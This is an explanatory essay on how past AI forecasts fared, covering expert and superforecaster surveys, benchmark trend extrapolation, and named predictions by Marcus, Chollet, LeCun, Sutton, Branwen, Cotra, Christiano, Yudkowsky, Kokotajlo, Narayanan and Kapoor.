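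When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the latest published time horizon was an hour and a half. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was only slightly below the panel's forecast for the whole year. On this subject, the superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts. They expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030.

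The Millennium Prize forecasts date from August and September 2025. A quarter of the expert panel gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Twelve months later, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a second prize problem, followed in November 2026.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises their reasons. The optimists often cited the head of DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, and another company solved it close to the date he had suggested. The sceptics cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on these problems. They also noted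 that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

That last argument gives probabilities close to the panel's median forecasts. If one problem is solved every 25 years on average, the chance that another will be solved is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' median forecasts were 10% and 20%. Few of them are likely to have done this calculation, but their forecasts allowed for almost no speedup from AI.

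Some of the low forecasts partly reflected the rules of the prize. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many sceptics thought this made a positive answer by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. These forecasts therefore can't be read simply as doubt about AI's mathematical ability.

### A percentage that was not a probability

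The survey reported by Murphy and colleagues asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario of AI progress matched reality better than a "moderate" or "slow" one. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels and outperforms any human software engineer. The average answer was 23%, which they originally reported as the chance of rapid progress by 2030.

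The answers to the two questions can differ greatly. Suppose a panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and thinks that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would choose it if it didn't. The panellist should expect 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% of the panel to choose "rapid". Someone who considers rapid progress impossible but expects 24% of colleagues to choose "rapid" by mistake would give the same answer. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question.

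Two readers pointed out the error, and the institute corrected the wording. It defended the question itself because, unlike a forecast of "rapid progress", a forecast of votes in 2030 can be scored by counting them. One of its researchers added that the criticism did not greatly affect the results, because each of the study's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. One of the critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario included robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. People who expected less than that had no better option to choose.

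Good Judgment, the company that manages the superforecasters, had a similar complaint. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it objected to the institute's summary of a question about when AI would match superforecasters. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how people read the answer.

### Why forecasts were mostly too low

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and revenue but overestimated robustness to altered pictures, the growth of supercomputers, public concern about AI and the 2025 score on SWE-bench. The largest underestimates were on mathematics and exam questions, where a program can check the answer and developers can train for the test.

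One likely cause is anchoring, or staying too close to a number one has just seen. Hypermind displayed the current record beside the forecast, and one participant suspected this lowered the forecasts of less informed people. Some of AI Digest's participants started from a SWE-bench record of 55%, because the site didn't add o3's 72% until several weeks after the survey opened. The old revenue figure may have had a similar effect.

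Another cause is that test scores usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. This happens even if the underlying ability improves at a steady rate. Suppose the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) grow fivefold each period. The table compares the resulting scores with a straight line through the first two.

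| | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds grow fivefold | 2% | 9% | 34% | 72% | 93% |
| Straight line | 2% | 9% | 17% | 24% | 31% |

Todd says he made this mistake in early 2025, when he did not fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Knowing about S-shaped curves would not have been enough, though, as FrontierMath shows. The record was 2% in November 2024, 24% in December after o3, and 40% at the end of 2025. If the odds of a correct answer had kept growing as they did between o3 and the end of 2025, the score in September 2026 would have been about 54%. Starting the trend one month earlier, to include o3's jump, gives about 88%, much closer to the actual 94%. The forecast depends almost entirely on whether the forecaster treats the jump as a one-off or as part of the trend. Todd had the same difficulty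 with the faster progress that began in 2024. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

Forecasters could have prepared for jumps by looking at the history of other benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7% to 49% within a year of publication. Scores on MATH made almost the same jump when Minerva appeared. A forecaster who knew about LAMBADA could still have put the most likely MATH score for 2022 near 13%, but should have given a score of 50% much more than a negligible chance.

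Narrow intervals made the errors more serious. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had a median of 80% for the best MATH score in 2024, almost the same as the 80.7% that Steinhardt forecast separately at about the same time. But the experts' 95th percentile was 95%, while Steinhardt's was 97.5%. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance that the result would exceed the experts' limit and only a 7% chance that it would exceed his. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, since most beginners underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

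The reasons some groups improved are less clear. People may have learned from earlier mistakes. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again, and Todd says his forecasts got better once he corrected his two errors. Formal questions may also improve forecasts even without such learning. Steinhardt noticed that the researchers who were so wrong in 2021 had been giving casual opinions in hallways, while those who did well a year later had written down numbers and could win some money.

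But the later groups were also made up of different people. AI Digest's participants expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. More than half a year later, most LEAP panellists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026, although they were more senior and better paid for their time. AI Digest attracts readers who already believe that AI is advancing quickly, and in 2025 that belief helped in predicting benchmark scores. Within the survey, however, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

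Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records of forecasting AI capabilities got them by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. The 2022 tournament supports this to some extent, since individuals failed to beat a simple trend. But in 2021 there were hardly any earlier MATH scores to extrapolate from. Nardo also warns that the method works much worse for politics, the economy and culture, where forecasters of AI have a poorer record.

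## Predictions and bets by named researchers and commentators

Nardo's successful forecasters extended trend lines, but most of the famous individual predictions about AI were based on arguments about what neural networks can learn. When forecasters publish their reasons, others can check those reasons as well as whether the predictions came true.

### Marcus on what deep learning could not do

The best-known sceptic is Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten weaknesses of deep learning. He argued that most of them arise because neural networks interpolate between the examples they have seen, while people learn rules that apply to anything.

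His simplest evidence was a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers. All the training numbers were even. The networks copied those numbers and some new even ones, but failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A person would have learned the rule "repeat the input" and applied it to odd numbers too.

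Marcus thought the networks of 2018 had the same problem. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 knows at once whether they have one, but deep learning worked best with thousands or millions of examples. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried deep learning on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

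In January 2018 Gary Marcus concluded that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and should be combined with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to variables as algebra and ordinary programs do. He also doubted that training networks to predict the next frame of a video would solve deep learning's problems. Five months later OpenAI published GPT, which learned in a similar way, by predicting the next word in text.

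Prominent deep learning researchers had similar doubts. Marcus quotes François Chollet of Google, who wrote in December 2017 that progress in vision and speech had reached diminishing returns. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who was "deeply suspicious" of the standard way of training them.

| Weakness in 2018 | Later record |
|---|---|
| Cannot learn from a definition or a few examples | GPT-3 could do this within a prompt by 2020 |
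| Cannot draw inferences that go beyond the text | A program scored 90% on Winograd schemas in 2019 |
| Cannot handle nested structure | Models write long programs and proofs |
| Needs huge amounts of data | Still true of pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Still true, although errors are rarer on many tasks |

Marcus qualified nine of his ten points with "thus far" and gave no dates, so most of the list described deep learning in 2018 fairly. He also implied that deep learning would not overcome these weaknesses by itself. That forecast was wrong for the first three rows of the table, but the problems in the last two rows remain.

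Marcus's recommendation of hybrid systems is harder to judge. AI agents now use symbolic tools to run programs and check proofs in Lean. But a neural network writes the programs and proofs, and it learned to do so mainly from data, without the built-in rules he had in mind.

### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

Marcus went further in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding, and that they are observed trends that may end, like Moore's law. He thought scaling might already be reaching its limits, because researchers had found that progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense faltered in models larger than GPT-3. When he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about someone who had added a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, it continued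 with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

He also cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, in which a program built from hand-written rules scored three times as much as the best neural network. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, so a player cannot rely on memorised layouts.

The forecast about reasoning failed quickly. Minerva's jump on competition mathematics came three months after the essay, and GPT-4 followed within a year. Marcus was right that larger models would still state falsehoods and that a lower loss doesn't guarantee any particular skill, which Schaeffer and colleagues later showed in detail. New methods made part of his argument outdated. Training on human feedback made models much more helpful without making them larger, and reasoning models improved by writing out long solutions. Neither advance shows that scaling up pretraining alone would have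 been enough.

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. He later told *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). That claim is much harder to refute than a claim that the field was already reaching its limits, because people disagree about what counts as AGI.

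In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress on unsolved mathematics problems. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but fourteen months later OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Chollet's test and LeCun's objection

Chollet thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knows, how much practice it gets and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Under this definition, a program that plays chess brilliantly after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays fairly well after twenty games.

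To test this ability, Chollet created ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has since published harder versions. In November 2026 it verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the third version with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% with the standard set-up.

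High scores don't settle Chollet's question, because he cared about efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure skill at one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence, and notes that ARC's creators largely control how the tasks are designed and revised. ARC showed that the fluent language models of the early 2020s lacked an ability most people have, but not that deep learning could never acquire it.

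Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more technical objection to language models. He argued in 2023 that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If each token had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and errors were permanent, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. But reasoning models do better by writing more, which contradicts the assumption that errors are permanent. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for going back and correcting its mistakes.

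LeCun also argued that text contains too little information about the physical world. In a January 2022 interview he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By spring 2023 GPT-4 answered such questions correctly. The slow progress of household robots fits his broader view better, though it may have other causes, such as a shortage of data on movement. He had long argued that most learning would come from predicting unlabelled data, and language models confirmed that.

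### Arguments for scale

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed from the history of the field that researchers usually plan as if computing power will stay the same. They build in their own knowledge of a problem, which helps at first but then holds the system back. As computing gets cheaper, a more general method that can use more of it does better.

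Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In the 1970s, statistical programs won a speech recognition contest against programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning were the two methods that could use unlimited computing power.

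Sutton chose his examples after the fact and made no dated forecast, but the next seven years mostly fit his argument. In the experiments by Tay and colleagues, the plain transformer overtook more elaborate designs as models grew. However, general methods differ greatly in how well they use compute, and the LSTM uses it less well than the transformer. Language models also depend heavily on human writing, while Sutton wanted systems that could make discoveries themselves instead of containing "what we have discovered". Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is closer to what he described.

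In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen set out the strong form of the hypothesis, that a suitable architecture needs only more parameters, data and compute to develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour. Branwen reasoned that predicting text gets harder as a model improves. The model first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar, and finally has to learn facts and reasoning to remove the remaining errors.

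Branwen's example is a sentence about Janelle, who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that can't match pronouns to names gives "he" and "she" equal odds, which adds one bit to its prediction error. Averaged over the sentence's roughly 70 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Branwen put the best models at 1 to 2 bits per character and people at about 0.7. He argued that most of what we call intelligence lies in that small remaining gap.

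He acknowledged that the argument had never quite convinced him before GPT-3, because the necessary scale might have been impossibly large. He had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters. He knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do. He agreed with Shazeer that the transformer mainly improved efficiency, and wrote that "even RNNs probably would've worked" at much greater expense.

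Branwen correctly predicted that scaling would keep improving models, but he misjudged how people would respond. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research plans, let alone start an arms race. By 2022 several companies had built models of similar size or larger.

In May 2022 he made forecasts for the next two years, and later added notes on how they turned out. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he expected video and music generation to improve greatly and suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden leap. He also thought large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. After ChatGPT, he called this his most important wrong prediction. He also forecast that large vision models would become robust to deliberately altered pictures, but this was still unproven in 2025.

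### Radiologists, driverless cars and code

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. According to Marcus's essay in Nautilus, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist by 2022. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to a count cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The page is on an anonymous website that uses AI models to check its verdicts.

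Those numbers refute Hinton's advice more clearly than they refute his technical claim. He treated finding tumours in scans as the whole job, but radiologists also consider patients' histories and talk to other doctors. A program could therefore become better at that task without reducing the number of radiologists, and cheaper scans could even increase demand for them.

Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted self-driving cars too early. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

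Branwen predicted in 2022 that the next two years would bring no major progress in self-driving cars, but by August 2024 Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving more than 100,000 paid driverless rides a week in a few American cities. Rare situations are a large part of the difficulty, because a car that handles nearly every minute of driving correctly can still be too dangerous to leave unattended. Marcus described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person standing in the road with a stop sign.

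Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve. AI Forecast Ledger counts the 90% forecast, which was due by September 2025, as missed. In October Amodei said that the figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but his original forecast was not limited to those companies. Writing 90% of the lines also does not mean doing 90% of the work, because programmers decide what to build and check the result.

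Todd found that the people who were too optimistic about recent progress were mainly company leaders, and only slightly so. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. For Amodei's forecast, that would move the date to between September 2025 and September 2026. Musk's forecasts would still have been wrong with this adjustment.

### Cotra's forecasts

In a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to use the brain's computing power to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as a central estimate for the brain. Someone aged about 30 has lived for a billion seconds, so learning over that lifetime would take 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating all of evolution might take 10⁴¹ FLOP. Most of her estimates lay between these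 extremes and were based on how much training a network of roughly the brain's size would need.

Ajeya Cotra weighted several estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI, then projected when a developer could afford that much as chips got cheaper, methods improved and budgets grew. She estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In August 2022 she moved the date to 2040, partly because she now thought automating AI research would be enough.

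PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, more than Cotra's lifetime estimate, but did not transform the world. She had given that estimate a weight of only 5%, so the result hardly counts against her model. Her assumption that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years is more doubtful. Halving it every two and a half years gives a 16-fold gain in a decade. Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving time of eight months, which gives a gain of about 33,000-fold. Even if the true gain is much smaller than that, her assumption made her dates too late.

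In January 2026 Cotra forecast what the best model's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. It was about five hours at the time, and the trend since 2019 implied an increase to somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 hours.

A few weeks later METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The February measurement was very uncertain and had not passed her median. The Information reported that by November the best models could complete tasks of about a working week. If so, the outcome is close to the 40 hours at the top of her January interval, and her revised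 guess may prove too high. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

She had also named ten practical achievements for 2026, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, so she expected about five to happen. By 13 August AI had clearly managed two: finishing a *Pokémon* game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. Three more were unclear: planning a child's birthday party, making a simple choose-your-own-adventure game from a one-paragraph prompt, and writing a publishable mathematics paper. Agents had the results for such a paper but perhaps could not explain them. Cotra estimated in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

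### The olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI safety, disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden leaps. They spent much of late 2021 looking for an event to which they assigned different odds. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

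Christiano had given an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky had given it 16%. They agreed to score the bet by the ratio of the probabilities they had given to the outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain a factor of 16/8 = 2, or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain a factor of 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit. Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. Because both men had considered gold unlikely, their Brier scores on this question would be 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

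Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the "hardest problem" in any of those years. This normally meant problem 6, but it meant problem 3 if problem 3 was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra. In 2024 DeepMind's system solved problem 6, an algebra problem that only five contestants got right. The result didn't count because problem 3 was about combinatorics, which made it the "hardest problem", and the system didn't solve it.

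Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) also cautions that the 2025 systems might have missed gold on a different set of problems. The five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far beyond any system.

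### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *What 2026 looks like*. He described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, then the most plausible 2023 given that 2022, and so on up to 2026. This method produces a consistent story, but any early mistake affects everything after it. If each of the five years had a 60% chance of going roughly as described, the whole story would have about an 8% chance. Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from his story quickly.

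A reader later graded his predictions for the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, which is still impressive for such detailed claims. Some events happened earlier than he predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The wave of AI-generated propaganda he expected did not arrive.

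In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates programming in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario with actual events. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario and estimated that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

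| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall percentage depends on how the team combined the measures. The mean is 75% and the median 84% if every prediction counts equally, instead of being averaged by category. METR's time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in the team's intended model, but only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. The team also graded its own predictions, although it published the individual results.

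At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's progression from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected it even later because they thought growth in compute and staff would slow. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The scenario had described the course the authors considered most likely, which can be much earlier than their median forecasts.

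Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted. They were surprised that their own model had been too slow. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

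Everyone on the team now thought that automated researchers would probably surpass the best human research teams in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their extrapolations put the arrival of the automated researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

The November figure covers only one quantity, the speed-up of AI research, which the team had rated as behind schedule in February. It doesn't show that the whole scenario was ahead of schedule. It also relies mainly on METR's uncertain estimate for one company. The team published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

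### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing new methods, such as language models, developing useful products, and getting people and businesses to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limits. A hospital that buys a better program still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

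On this view, rapid progress on benchmarks is compatible with slow economic change. Radiology is a good example, and Todd's finding that AI had no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026 is also consistent with it. But some adoption has been fast. By the end of 2025, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks, while most forecasters on the LEAP panel had expected 4%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue also exceeded forecasts.

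Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities, and twenty months is too short to settle a forecast about decades. They disagree with the *AI 2027* team mainly about whether AI has to spread through the economy before its progress can accelerate. AI companies can use their own models to do research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. If that research produces much better models, invention could speed up while most businesses are still adopting older products. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this fast takeoff, and METR's findings at Anthropic are early evidence against their view, though only for one company's well-specified tasks.

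### Why remembered predictions mislead

Famous predictions are a biased sample, because bold claims by famous people get more attention than a cautious median forecast. AI Forecast Ledger, which collects "the loudest public predictions", had settled five forecasts by September 2026. Four were too optimistic about AI, including Hinton's and Amodei's. But Todd, who examined surveys and forecasting panels, found that almost everyone had been too pessimistic. Obscure forecasters can be too bold as well. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a social media user who expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of the year. The best score it cites is 37.2%.

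The same process selects successes. If a thousand people each guess the answers to ten even-odds questions, on average about one will get all ten right and may gain a reputation for foresight. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 scenario for a workshop where others also wrote scenarios, which few readers remember. Luck probably doesn't explain 19 correct predictions out of 35 on such specific matters, but *AI 2027* is the fairest test of his skill because he was already well known when he published it.

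Vague wording makes it easier to claim success afterwards. "Hitting a wall" could mean that progress will stop, that it will slow down, or that one method will never reach human-level intelligence. Amodei's "90% of code" could refer to one company or the whole world. Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided this ambiguity by specifying the contest, the years and the rule for choosing the hardest problem.

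People's memory of their predictions also changes once they know the outcome, an effect called hindsight bias. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

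Branwen describes a similar reaction to GPT-3 in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He recalls that many researchers dismissed the paper as disappointing when it appeared in May 2020. Half a year later, he writes, researchers were saying that they had predicted the result all along and that anyone could have extrapolated it.

In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later criticised his scenario to produce an equally detailed and more accurate one that they had written in 2021.
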